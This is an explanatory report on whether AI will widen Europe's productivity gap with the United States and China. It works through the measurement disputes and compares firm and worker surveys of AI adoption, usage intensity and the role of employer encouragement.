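# AI and the European economy: productivity, jobs and the risk of falling behind the United States and China

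## What relative economic decline means and where Europe started

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as drafting a contract, writing code or spotting a faulty part on a production line. Economists class it with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that can change how almost any industry works. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable systems. The 27 countries of the European Union (EU) mostly buy these systems from abroad, and many European politicians and economists fear that Europe's economy will become weaker relative to those of the United States and China.

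Europeans worried about falling behind economically before AI. The best-known account of that worry is *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote for the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the figures he used, European productivity had nearly caught up with America's by 1995, then fell behind again as the internet spread. Draghi sees AI as a chance to catch up, but also as a field in which Europe is already behind.

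### Productivity and relative decline

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker where a source uses that. For a whole country, output usually means gross domestic product (GDP). Labour productivity can grow because workers get more equipment and software, which economists call capital deepening. It can also grow because the same hours and the same capital yield more than before, and that part is total factor productivity (TFP):

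growth in output per hour = contribution of capital deepening + growth in TFP

Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly, so they subtract the contributions of labour and capital from growth and call the remainder TFP. The OECD cautions that this remainder includes measurement errors as well as improvements in technology and management. When a haulage firm buys servers and an AI scheduling program, the purchase counts as capital deepening. If its drivers then make more deliveries than the extra capital can account for, the surplus counts as TFP.

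Relative decline is a fall in Europe's output or income compared with that of other economies. Europe need not shrink for it to happen. Let R₀ be the ratio of European to American output today, and let the two economies grow at yearly rates g(E) and g(U). After t years the ratio is

R(t) = R₀ × [(1 + g(E)) / (1 + g(U))]^t

Suppose Europe's economy grows by 1.0% a year and the US economy by 1.5%. After ten years, European output is about 10% higher and US output about 16% higher. The ratio of European to US output has fallen to (1.010/1.015)^10 = 0.952 of its starting value, a relative decline of 4.8%, even though European output grew every year.

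### Whether countries compete

Large economies are each other's customers and suppliers, so a richer America is a bigger market for European goods and a source of cheaper imports. This makes a falling ratio different from a company's falling market share. The economist Paul Krugman made this argument in response to Jacques Delors, then head of the Commission, who told European leaders in June 1993 that unemployment came from a lack of competitiveness with the United States and Japan. Krugman thought this was simply wrong. In *Competitiveness*, Krugman (1994) pointed out that a firm, unlike a country, goes out of business if it cannot pay its workers and suppliers. Rival firms also buy little from each other. Coca-Cola's gains come largely at Pepsi's expense, because Pepsi's workers buy hardly any Coke.

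Krugman also tested whether international competition determined living standards. If it did, a country's purchasing power should grow noticeably more slowly than its output, because it would have to keep cutting its export prices to find buyers. Between 1973 and 1990, American output per hour grew by 0.73% a year, and the purchasing power of that output by 0.65%. Nearly all of the slowdown in purchasing power growth since the 1960s came from weaker productivity growth at home. He reported similar results for the European Community and Japan.

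Much of Krugman's argument still holds. American growth does not in itself make Europeans poorer. Draghi accepts a good deal of the argument. He calls for higher productivity growth and warns against treating competitiveness as a zero-sum contest for market share. *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness*, an article on Krugman's essay, argues that policymakers never understood competitiveness in quite the way Krugman assumed.

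But Krugman made two concessions, and both matter more now. One concerns the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. By Draghi's figures, trade was 43% of GDP in the EU in 2019 and 26% in the United States, so Europe has more to lose if its export prices fall. Draghi also cites an ECB finding that China now competes directly with euro area exporters in close to 40% of sectors, up from 25% in 2002. AI could improve or worsen Europe's terms of trade. In the speech *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026), a member of the ECB's Executive Board, notes that a surge in American productivity should make American exports cheaper and so raise real wages in the euro area, unless it pushes European firms out of technology-intensive industries.

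Krugman also conceded that faster-growing countries gain status and power. Three decades later, in *Challenging the Narrative of European Decline*, he says the real risk to Europe is that the United States or China might use that power to cut it off from technologies it does not make.

Slow growth would also matter if Europe had no rivals. Draghi's report projects that by 2040 the EU's workforce will be shrinking by close to 2 million people a year. If labour productivity kept growing at 0.7% a year, its average since 2015, total output would stay constant until 2050, while the costs of pensions, defence and the energy transition rose.

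### The starting position

The OECD finds that EU output per hour, measured at constant prices, fell from roughly 90% of the American level in 2000 to 75% in 2024. Growth rates in the same chapter and in the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) show when the gap widened.

| Growth in output per hour, % a year | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2024, average | 1.1 | 1.8 |
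| 2010–19, average | 1.2 | under 1.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 2025, preliminary | 1.4 | 1.7 |

With the long-run averages, the formula above gives (1.011/1.018)^29 = 0.82, a relative decline of about 18% over 29 years. Output per hour grew faster in the United States than in Europe before the financial crisis, at 2.3% a year, but European productivity grew at least as fast as American productivity in the 2010s. The United States grew faster again in 2024.

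The European recovery of 2025 deserves some caution because Ireland recorded the strongest increase, and multinational companies book profits there that have little to do with work done in Ireland. De Vries and McKeogh (2026) found in *Q1 2026* that, excluding Ireland's erratic figures, euro area output per hour rose by only 0.6% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

Output per head, which is closer to what people mean by prosperity, depends on hours as well:

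output per head = output per hour × hours worked per head

EU output per head was 34% below the US level in 2023, after adjusting for price levels, compared with 31% below in 2002. Draghi attributes around 70% of this gap to lower productivity and the rest to fewer hours worked. A rough calculation supports his estimate. EU output per head is 66% of the US level and output per hour is 75%, so hours worked per head must be about 88%. In logarithms, which let the two factors be added, productivity's share of the gap is ln 0.75 / ln 0.66, or 69%.

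In a February 2026 speech, published on the website of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a central banker put the emphasis nearly the other way. According to the speech, if people in the euro area worked as many hours as Americans, output per head would be 21% higher, closing about two-thirds of the gap. The two claims conflict less than they seem to. The speech covers only the euro area, which excludes Poland, Romania and Hungary, and its numbers imply a gap of about 24%, not 34%. The productivity shortfall is smaller there, so hours explain a larger share of the gap. Shorter hours are also partly leisure, which GDP does not count.

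China started far poorer than Europe and has been catching up fast, so Europe's share of their combined output was bound to fall. That fall is not evidence that anything went wrong in Europe. *On the US-EU Debate*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, observes that Europe and the United States are both in relative decline by this measure.

### How far Europe has really fallen

Even the comparison with the United States is disputed. Comparing output across countries requires purchasing power parities (PPPs), exchange rates that equalise what money buys, and there are two ways to apply them. The OECD, for its 75% figure, fixes prices in a base year and applies each country's measured growth from there. The other method compares the two economies each year at that year's prices. Krugman reports that, by this second method, euro area output per hour did not fall relative to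 the American level, going from about 86% of it in 2000 to 87% in 2024.

Krugman (2026), in *Europe v America*, explains the puzzle with a simplified example. The United States and the EU each have 100 workers. Half the American workers make technology, and all the other workers in both economies make ordinary goods with equal productivity. Then productivity in technology doubles and its price halves. Measured at the old prices, American output rises by 50% while European output stays the same. Measured at the new prices, the gap between the two economies is the same as before, because twice as much technology sells for the same total. Europeans benefit too, because they pay half as much for technology.

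Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano reply in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity* (2026) that a yardstick that changes every year cannot measure growth. They argue that France keeps pace with the United States on Krugman's method only because, between 1995 and 2024, the purchasing power parity between the two countries moved about 18 log points away from what their inflation rates would imply. Krugman objects that the constant-price series would put Dutch output per hour about 25% above the American level in 2000, which he finds absurd. Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano accept that result.

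Both sides accept that European productivity growth has trailed that of the United States for three decades. Aghion and his colleagues make the stronger case about the volume of goods and services produced, though the size of the gap is uncertain. Erixon (2024) puts Europe 16.3% behind in 1995, while Draghi's series, which covers eleven countries and uses different prices, puts it only 5% behind. Krugman's series is more relevant for comparing what an hour of work can buy in Europe and in the United States.

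This disagreement matters for AI. If AI companies compete hard and pass their gains on to customers through lower prices, Europe could slide on the OECD's measure but lose little purchasing power. If they keep the gains as profits and high salaries, Europe loses on both. Krugman thinks competition among American technology firms has passed most of their earlier gains on to customers. Aghion and his colleagues say that the American lead has raised American wages and profits, and that the gap is widening.

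### The internet as precedent

Draghi's explanation for the lost decades is that Europe failed to capitalise on the first digital revolution, both in creating technology companies and in spreading digital tools through the rest of the economy. He puts most of the weight on the information and communication technology (ICT) sector. Leave out computer manufacturing and information services, and from 2000 to 2019 productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the United States and 0.6% in the ten EU countries with suitable data. Since the whole EU grew 0.2 to 0.3 points faster than those ten, the remaining difference is close to zero. (Draghi also blames regulation and fragmented markets for the weakness of the sector.)

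This calculation excludes companies that make digital technology, such as chip designers and cloud computing providers, but includes companies that use it, such as banks that process loans with it. Draghi's report acknowledges that American finance and professional services also pulled ahead, thanks to heavy use of digital tools, and that European strength in vehicle manufacturing, farming and retail offset this in the total. So the near-zero remainder does not prove that Europe used computers as well as America did.

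Jonathan Dupont and Rafi Pollack-Joyce give technology makers a much smaller role in *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy*, a comment piece published on the website Encompass in October 2026. They estimate that 13 American technology giants account for only around a fifth of the transatlantic gap in labour productivity, which would be about 5 of the 25 points on the OECD's figures. The estimate is rough, since they give no method and say that national accounts rule out an exact comparison. It also covers only 13 companies, while Draghi's calculation covers the whole ICT sector, and it concerns today's gap in levels, including any shortfall from before 2000, while his concerns growth since then. The two estimates could therefore both be right. Dupont and Pollack-Joyce conclude that using a technology matters much more than creating it. This is plausible, but their estimate cannot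 establish it, because the other four-fifths of the gap includes every other difference between the two economies, not just the use of technology.

The internet boom is a worrying precedent because the gains in measured productivity were so concentrated. Information technology makes up about 8% of American private output but produced about 45% of the country's productivity growth since 1988, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago finding that both Krugman and his critics cite. AI development is also concentrated in the United States, often in the same companies. Lane adds that AI could matter more than the internet did because it may speed up research itself, and so raise the rate of growth as well as the level of output. If growth rates differ for long, the gap in output between economies compounds.

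Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski, economists at the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, argue that Europe's large industrial base lets it gain a good deal by using AI, even if it doesn't lead in developing it. Lane agrees that adoption is decisive, but warns that slower and more uneven adoption than in the United States could widen the gap again.

AI can change the ratios above only if European firms and workers use it, and if the gain in output per hour outweighs the disruption and the spending on software and training. Gains in individual firms raise growth across the whole economy only if they are large and widespread enough. The effect on jobs depends on whether firms use the gain to sell more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer. The income could go to European workers, the owners of European firms, customers through lower prices, or suppliers abroad. By Lane's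 figures, payments by euro area residents to the owners of intellectual property located in the United States have risen fivefold in a decade. He takes this as a sign that American investment also raises productivity overseas, but the fees are income for the American owners.

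## How many European, American and Chinese firms and workers use AI

Estimates of the share of European firms that use AI run from 4% to about two-thirds. The 4% estimate covers EU firms that use AI to produce their goods or services, while the higher one, from the European Central Bank's survey of firms, includes any firm with employees who use AI. Both could be right, because an adoption rate is the share of firms or workers who say they use AI, and that depends on what they are asked. Comparisons with the United States or China are harder still because statisticians there usually ask different questions.

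### Why the surveys disagree

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates the largest European survey. In the first quarter of 2025, national statistical agencies surveyed 157,000 firms with at least ten employees and asked for responses from the people who made decisions about computing. The questionnaire lists eight technologies, including text mining, speech recognition, software that writes text or code, and self-driving vehicles, rather than asking whether a firm uses "AI". Firms that tick at least one count as users. By this definition, 20.0% of EU firms used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Denmark had the highest rate, at 42%, and Romania the lowest, at 5.2%.

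A survey's list of technologies reminds people of uses they might not think of as AI, but it misses any technology that isn't on it. Eurostat added the generation of pictures, video and sound only in 2025. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the fullest comparison of AI use in Europe and the United States, notes that a firm using only such tools counted as a non-user in 2024 and as a user in 2025. The new category was the second most common in 2025, so part of the rise in reported AI use that year may come from the longer list. It is hard to tell how much, because the tools also improved a great deal between the two surveys.

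The purpose makes an even bigger difference. According to Eurostat, only 4% of EU firms use AI in production or service processes, for example to find defects or predict when a machine will need repair. Five times as many use it for any purpose, including marketing, accounting and computer security. A survey limited to production will therefore miss most users.

Surveys also differ in the smallest firms they include. Eurostat covers firms with at least ten employees, the European Investment Bank's (EIB) 2025 investment survey covers those with at least five, and the US Census Bureau includes employers of every size. Small firms use AI less, so including more of them lowers the measured rate. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, found that smaller firms used AI less than larger ones in every country studied.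 In the United States, Bick and colleagues similarly found that 53% of workers at sites with more than 250 employees used generative AI, compared with 26% at sites with fewer than ten.

A related choice is whether each firm counts once or in proportion to its size. Eurostat and the Census Bureau publish shares of firms, so a joinery with 12 employees counts as much as Airbus. The EIB weights firms by value added, which is their contribution to economic output. In its survey 44% of large EU firms used generative AI, 28% of firms with 5 to 249 employees did, and the overall rate was 37%. If w is the weight of the large firms, then

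44w + 28(1 − w) = 37

and w is 9/16, or about 56%. Large firms are a tiny minority of all firms, yet they carry more than half the weight in this result. If every firm had counted once, the same answers would have given a rate of 28% or less. Neither method is wrong. Value added is the better weight for judging how much of the economy AI has reached, and a simple count of firms is better for judging how far it has spread among small businesses.

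Informal use is the hardest to count. An employee who drafts emails with a free chatbot will answer yes in a survey of workers, but the firm's head of computing may not know about it. The European Central Bank's survey counts a lot of light use, since only 7% of the firms in it used AI significantly. Results also depend on who answers. Bick and colleagues discuss a survey of senior executives by Yotzov and colleagues, which found that 65% of German firms used AI, compared with 26% in Eurostat's survey. The executive survey gives more weight to firms with more employees, but that explains little of the difference, since removing the weights from the American results lowers the rate only from 78% to 69%. Large firms also seem to be overrepresented. About 30% of the American firms in the sample had at least 100 employees, compared with about 2% of all American firms. The executives also answered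 a question about their own use of AI first, which may have led some to confuse it with their firm's use.

Country rankings, as well as averages, differ between surveys. Romania has the lowest rate of AI use in the EU in Eurostat's figures, but in the EIB survey its rate is 30%, ahead of France at 24% and Italy at 20%. Some of this difference may be chance, because the EIB interviewed only about 440 firms in the average EU country. Finland, Denmark and the Netherlands rank high in both surveys, so their high rankings are more reliable than the low rankings of Romania or France.

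### American and European firms

The US Census Bureau surveys a sample of about 1.2 million employers, split into six groups that answer in turn. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. In the first quarter of 2025, about 7% had. The closest European figure is Eurostat's 4% for the same quarter. Bick and colleagues treat this gap as evidence that American firms are ahead.

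The figures are only roughly comparable. The American one includes firms with fewer than ten employees and covers only two weeks, both of which probably lower it. The wording of the American question could have raised it. A European firm that used AI only for marketing could tick marketing, while an American firm that did the same had only one question and may have answered yes. The Census Bureau apparently meant its question to cover more than production in the strict sense, although its own testing suggests that respondents read it narrowly.

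In November 2025 the US Census Bureau began asking firms about their use of AI in any business function, and found that 17% used it. Eurostat had found a rate of 20% in Europe more than half a year earlier. Taken at face value, these figures would put Europe ahead.

Bick and colleagues think the 17% is much too low. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI in production is a good predictor of the share using it for any purpose (the correlation is 0.86). From this they estimate that if 7% of a country's firms used AI in production, about 34% would use it for some purpose, which is roughly the Dutch rate. Multiplying the 7% by five gives a similar figure of 35%, since five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production.

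The single general question probably explains part of why 34% is double 17%. When the Census Bureau asked about a detailed list of technologies in a supplement in the winter of 2023–24, it found higher rates than with its standard question. The small firms in the American sample do not explain the difference, since a similar gap remains when the Census data cover only firms with ten or more employees. But the estimate of 34% depends on American firms dividing their AI use between production and other purposes as European firms do. If a loose reading of the old question raised the American production rate by one percentage point, the estimate would be about five points too high. The true American figure on Eurostat's definition could be well below 34%, but these data are not enough to tell by how much.

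The EIB avoided this problem by asking EU and US firms the same question. Between April and July 2025, its interviewers telephoned about 12,000 firms in the EU and 801 in the United States. They asked about "systematic use of generative AI tools to improve processes", and whether the company invested in such tools, so casual use by staff should mostly not count. In the EU, 37% of firms said yes, compared with 36% in the United States.

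This is close to a tie, but the American sample is small. The EIB's sampling tolerances imply a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference, so the data fit anything from an American lead of 5 points to a European lead of 7. The survey also leaves out much of the service economy, including banks, law firms and consultancies. Its "services" category covers shops, wholesalers, hotels and restaurants, and its "infrastructure" category covers utilities, transport and information technology. Much of the work in the missing firms consists of reading and writing documents, so if American firms have a lead in AI use, it could well be largest there.

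The difference is clearer in manufacturing, where Europe leads. In the same survey, 48% of EU manufacturers used big data analytics or AI, compared with 28% of American ones. This category is broader than generative AI and includes statistical analysis of machine data, which many factories did long before chatbots. The American figure also comes from only part of an already small sample. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, which suggests that European firms are not behind in every kind of AI.

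Eurostat's AI adoption rate for Europe was about 8% in both 2021 and 2023, then more than doubled by 2025. Differences between countries have also grown. Bick and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation of national rates rose from 4.9 percentage points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025. Most of the countries that led in 2021 still led in 2025, by a wider margin.

The newest figures are higher, though they have no American counterpart. In October 2026 a Eurobarometer survey, one of the EU's regular opinion polls, found that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies used "AI and algorithmic management", and that another 21% planned to. The headline of EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) leaves out algorithmic management, which means digital systems that help managers assign tasks, plan shifts or judge performance. Some of these systems contain no AI,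 so the 42% is not an adoption rate for AI alone and cannot be compared with Eurostat's 20% to measure growth. In December 2026, Euronews' *AI benefits for businesses* (2026) reported a new survey in which most EU firms used generative AI. The 2025 levels are clearly out of date, and American levels will have risen too.

### American and European workers

Surveys of workers avoid several of these problems. They count each worker once, so employers are weighted by how many people work there, and they include informal use. Bick and colleagues ran the best-matched survey of this kind in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They questioned about 5,000 workers per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 per country in January and February 2026.

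The respondents came from the online panels of Bilendi, a commercial survey company. They were 18 to 67 years old (up to 63 in France) and had been at work in the previous week. The researchers set quotas so that each sample would resemble the country's workforce, then weighted the answers to correct the remaining differences. They briefly defined generative AI, giving ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They modelled the question on one that the US government had used since 1984 to track computer use at work.

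In early 2026, 43% of American workers said they used AI, compared with 32% in the six European countries surveyed. European rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom.

Because the survey uses an online panel, its respondents may be unusually likely to use chatbots. That would raise the measured rate in every country, but it would distort the gap between countries only if the bias were larger in some than in others. Earlier American rounds of the survey closely matched government figures for employment, hours and earnings, which the researchers had not used to select the sample. Their estimate of ChatGPT use was also close to that of a survey that selected people by home address and included people without internet access.

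The main check on Bick and colleagues' figures for Europe is Eurostat's 2025 household survey, which measured how many people had used generative AI for work in the previous three months. The two surveys rank countries similarly, with a correlation of 0.88. Their results differ by less than 4 percentage points in France, Sweden and the Netherlands, but by 10 in Germany and 12.5 in Italy. Eurostat's figure for Italy is the lower one and may be too low. Eurostat found that 19.9% of Italians had used generative AI for any purpose within three months, while an Italian survey a year earlier found that 20.1% had done so within a single month. If Eurostat were right about Italy, the American lead would be larger than Bick and colleagues found.

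The 32% figure includes the United Kingdom, which has left the EU, and leaves out Spain, Poland and the rest of eastern Europe. A true EU average would probably be lower, since AI use in most of eastern and southern Europe is low in the Eurostat data. The survey also misses some AI use, because people who read an AI summary above their search results may not think of it as using AI.

The gap may be widening. The American rate rose by 3.6 percentage points between the two rounds, which were about eight months apart, while the German, French and Italian rates rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. With samples of this size, chance alone can easily move a country's rate by 2 points between rounds. The American rise is therefore probably real, but it is less certain that it was larger than the European rises.

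Americans and Europeans differ less in their use of generative AI outside work than at work. In relative terms, the share of Americans using it in private life was 11% to 41% higher than the shares in the European countries, while the share using it at work was 18% to 68% higher. Europeans are evidently willing to use the tools, so part of the difference is due to their workplaces.

### Intensity of use

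A worker who asks a chatbot one question a week and a programmer who uses AI all day count equally in an adoption rate, so Bick and colleagues also asked users how many days they had used AI in the past week and for how long each day. In early 2026, Americans spent 5.2% of all working hours using generative AI, counting non-users as zero. That was roughly double the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands, and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

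These gaps are much larger than the gaps in adoption, because American users also use AI more. The two effects multiply:

share of all hours spent using AI = share of workers who use AI × share of users' hours spent using it

Dividing the share of all work hours spent using AI by the share of workers who use it gives the share of the average user's hours spent on AI. For the United States, 5.2% divided by 43% is about 12%, or nearly five hours in a 40-hour week. For the United Kingdom, about 2.6% divided by 36% is 7%, or a little under three hours. The share of workers who use AI is 1.2 times as high in the United States as in the United Kingdom, but the average American user spends about 1.7 times as much of the week on it. Lighter use by British users therefore explains more of the gap between the two countries than the smaller share of users does. The Italian figures imply that users in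 Italy spend less than 7% of their hours on AI.

These are rough estimates, since people chose from ranges such as "15 to 60 minutes" and the researchers used a value within each range. They counted "more than 4 hours" as four hours, which understates how long the heaviest users spend. Time is also an imperfect measure of use now that a worker can give an AI agent a job in a minute and let it run all afternoon.

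Firms differ in a similar way. In the EIB survey, 81% of American firms that use AI did so in at least two areas of the business, compared with 55% of EU firms that use AI. (The EIB's press release has "more than two", but its full report has "at least two".) These percentages are based on 213 American firms and 3,984 EU firms. Because the American sample is small, the 81% could be off by about 9 points, far less than the 26-point gap.

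American firms were ahead in most of the areas the EIB asked about. Among firms that use AI, 84% in the United States and 60% in the EU used it for internal processes, and 67% and 44% used it for marketing and sales. The gap was widest in human resources, at 48% against 19%. European users were slightly more likely to use AI in product development, at 25% against 21%. The shares for all six areas add up to an average of 2.8 areas per user in the United States and 2.0 in the EU. If the same percentages hold for the 36% of American firms and 37% of EU firms that use generative AI, about 29% of American firms and 20% of EU firms use it in two or more areas.

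Counting the areas in which a firm uses AI doesn't show how intensively it uses it. A firm that occasionally uses a chatbot for job adverts and newsletters counts as using AI in two areas, one more than a carmaker that has rebuilt its design work around AI. Workers' answers about hours avoid this problem, and they also show more intensive use in the United States. The Eurobarometer results are consistent with light use in Europe. According to EUbusiness, most companies were still using these systems in a limited and experimental way. The most common use was customer service, at 47%, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated.

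AI companies also publish figures based on customers' recorded use rather than their memory, and some of these rank countries differently from surveys. Microsoft estimated that about 28% of working-age Americans used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025, compared with about 44% of working-age people in France, where the survey by Bick and colleagues found that few workers use AI. Microsoft adjusts data from its own products for other devices and for internet access, so errors in the adjustment could raise or lower a whole country's figure. It also counts private use and anyone who tried a chatbot even once. Its figures give reason to doubt that Europeans in general are slow to try AI, but they are weak evidence of how much Europeans use it at work.

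The table below gives the figures where the same survey, or a similar question, covered both sides.

| Measure | Date | Europe | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Early 2026 | 32% (six countries) | 43% | Bick and colleagues |
| Working hours spent using generative AI | Early 2026 | About 2.6% in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands; under 1.8% in Germany, France and Italy | 5.2% | Bick and colleagues |
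| Firms that use generative AI, weighted by value added | Mid-2025 | 37% (EU) | 36% | EIB |
| AI-using firms that use it in at least two areas | Mid-2025 | 55% (EU) | 81% | EIB |
| Firms that use AI in production (questions differ) | Early 2025 | 4% (EU) | 7% | Bick and colleagues |

The EIB found that European and American firms were about equally likely to use AI, while Bick and colleagues found that the share of workers using it was 11 percentage points higher in the United States. Both can be true, because a firm counts as a user whether one department uses AI or everyone does. The EIB also left out banks and professional firms, and it surveyed the whole EU but not the United Kingdom. Both surveys found that American users do more with AI than European users, and the difference is large compared with the likely errors. Europe therefore lags mainly in how much its users do with AI, at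 least among firms, so persuading more firms to start using it would leave much of the gap in place.

### China

None of these surveys covers China, and the best-known Chinese numbers are targets. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through industry, consumer products and public services. It calls for new intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets apply to a loosely defined group of products, not to the share of firms using AI. China could make much of the progress towards them through sales of phones and cars with built-in AI, even if few factories or offices changed how they work.

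The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, reported that 515 million people, or 36.5% of the population, were using generative AI in June 2025. In Eurostat's household survey, the nearest EU equivalent, about 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used it in the previous three months. These figures suggest broadly similar use among the general public in mid-2025, though the age groups and definitions differ. Microsoft's estimate for China is far lower, at about 16% of working-age people, but it is probably less reliable because Microsoft's products give it little data on a market where most people use Chinese chatbots. None of these figures separates use at work from private use, so there is no Chinese figure comparable to the 43% and 32% above.

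Industrial robots are easier to compare, because the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, counts them the same way everywhere. In 2024 Chinese factories installed about 295,000, more than half the world total, compared with about 68,000 in the EU and 34,000 in the United States. China has far more factories and factory workers, so the totals exaggerate its lead in automation. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, without any AI. Eurostat counts a robot as AI only if it decides how to move by observing its surroundings. China is automating its factories on a much larger scale than Europe and has more machines to which manufacturers could add AI, but the robot figures don't measure how many of its firms already use AI.

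## Why AI use differs between European firms and countries

European and American workers can get mostly the same AI tools at about the same price. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus value added tax in Europe, and the basic version is free in both. Price therefore can't explain why more workers use generative AI for their jobs in the United States than in the six European countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed.

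### The mix of workers and firms

Some of the gap could exist because more Americans have the kinds of jobs in which people everywhere use AI. In the seven countries surveyed, AI use is on average 25 percentage points higher among university graduates than among other workers, and 14 points higher among workers aged 45 or under than among older ones. Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition separates the part of the gap due to such differences between workforces from the rest.

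Suppose 60% of American employees work in offices, and 50% of office workers and 20% of other employees use AI. The overall rate is then 38%. Suppose also that in a European country only 40% of employees work in offices, and 40% of office workers and 20% of other employees use AI, so the overall rate is 28%. If this country kept its own mix of jobs but had American rates of use within each kind of job, its overall rate would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%. So six points of the ten-point gap come from the mix of jobs, and four come from European office workers using AI less than American ones.

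With many characteristics at once, the calculation is

A(E) − A(U) = [X(E) − X(U)] × b(U) + X(E) × [b(E) − b(U)]

Here A is the adoption rate, X is the share of workers with each characteristic, and b is the effect of each characteristic on the chance that someone uses AI. E stands for the European country and U for the United States. The first product is the part of the gap due to the mix of workers. (The paper prints X(U) in the second product, but then the two parts would not generally add up to the gap. The first part is the same either way.) The second part includes anything the survey did not measure, though economists often attribute it to behaviour.

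Bick and colleagues found an average gap in AI use of 10.9 percentage points between American and European employees, and attributed 6.1 points of it, about 55%, to differences in the mix of workers and firms. Occupation, industry and firm size accounted for two-thirds of that part, and age, education and sex for the rest. The results differ widely between countries. The mix explains all of Sweden's gap but none of Britain's, because Britain's mix favours AI use more than America's does.

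### Encouragement from employers

When Bick and colleagues also included whether workers said their employer encouraged them to use AI, the decomposition accounted for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries and 67% in the United Kingdom. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap. In *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, the Harvard economist Raffaella Sadun describes this figure once as 80% of the whole gap and once as 80% of what the mix leaves unexplained. The first description matches the paper by Bick and colleagues. The 55% and the 80% can add up to more than 100% because they come from separate calculations and overlap. For example, if large firms encourage AI use more, some of the gap first attributed to firm size is then attributed to encouragement.

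Among workers whose employers gave them neither AI tools nor training, 47% of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who were not encouraged. Among workers who had tools but no encouragement or training, 21% used AI. Training made no difference once the researchers accounted for encouragement and tools. In the United States, 42% of employees had both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy.

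These findings don't prove that encouragement causes AI use. The same people reported both, and someone who uses a chatbot every day is more likely to remember a memo recommending it. Managers may also start promoting AI after their staff have shown that it works, or promote it mainly where it suits the work. In each case, the decomposition would attribute a large share of the gap to encouragement, even if more encouragement would do little to raise AI use.

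Mert Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"*, stresses that workers can start using a technology even if their employers have not adopted it. In the early 1980s, employees smuggled personal computers into offices and claimed them on expenses as "paperweights and office supplies". Americans also use generative AI more than Europeans do in their private lives, where employers have little direct influence. Private use may therefore explain part of the gap at work, although people also take home habits they learn at work. Demirer doubts that attitudes are the cause, since surveys find low trust in AI on both sides of the Atlantic. He lists other possible causes, including regulation, competition and market size, and calls for comparisons within firms.

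Sadun accepts that there is a gap but thinks its size is unclear, because surveys disagree. She mainly asks why European employers encourage AI use less. They may be adapting sensibly to labour law, regulation or the skills of their staff, or they may be failing to experiment or deferring to experts whose knowledge AI makes less valuable. If they are adapting sensibly, urging managers to promote AI would achieve little unless those conditions changed, whereas better management could close much of the gap if firms are failing.

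### Management and firm size

Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found in 2012 that American-owned establishments in Europe were better managed than others, and that this explained most of their higher returns on information technology. They operated under European law, so the law cannot have been the only obstacle to higher returns. But companies that expand abroad tend to be unusually good, so other firms in Europe might not have done as well with the same methods.

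AI use is also more common where firms are better managed. Across eight European countries, the correlation between management scores and the share of firms using AI is 0.81. This is weak evidence, because the scores come from manufacturers in 2013–14 and the countries differ in many other ways. A British government survey from 2023 is more convincing because it compares firms within one country. It found that 2% of the worst-managed tenth of firms used AI, compared with 20% of the best-managed tenth, and the pattern held after statisticians adjusted for size, age, industry and region.

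Bick and colleagues also found more AI use among workers who said their employers rewarded good performance and dealt with poor performance. This link disappeared when they compared workers with the same encouragement, tools and training. Well-managed firms therefore seem to spread AI by encouraging staff to use it and paying for tools and training, rather than by offering bonuses and leaving staff to adopt it on their own.

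Small firms are less likely than large firms to use AI, but those that do are at least as likely to use it heavily. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, analyse the ECB's December 2025 survey of 5,067 firms in 12 countries. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, 41% did not use AI at all, compared with 13% of firms with at least 250. But about 7–8% of firms in every size group made significant use of it.

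Bick and colleagues found that Americans used AI more than Europeans in larger workplaces, but not consistently in workplaces with fewer than ten people. Low use in small firms therefore does little to explain why Europeans use AI less than Americans in similar workplaces.

### Skills, data, old systems and money

The ECB survey asked firms for their two main reasons for not using AI, or not using it more. Only the 4,614 firms that did not use AI, or did not use it significantly, were asked, so the answers describe obstacles to expanding AI use as well as to starting.

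| Reason given, % | All firms | Fewer than 250 employees | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of AI skills | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| Data, privacy or ethical concerns | 19 | 16 | 23 |
| Incompatible software or hardware | 19 | 17 | 23 |
| AI is not useful for the firm | 16 | 20 | 8 |

Another 13% cited distrust of AI's results, and 9% said it costs more than it is worth. Ferrando and colleagues describe these as percentages of firms, but they are probably percentages of all the reasons given, because the six figures add up to about 100% even though each firm could give two reasons. If so, up to half of the firms named skills.

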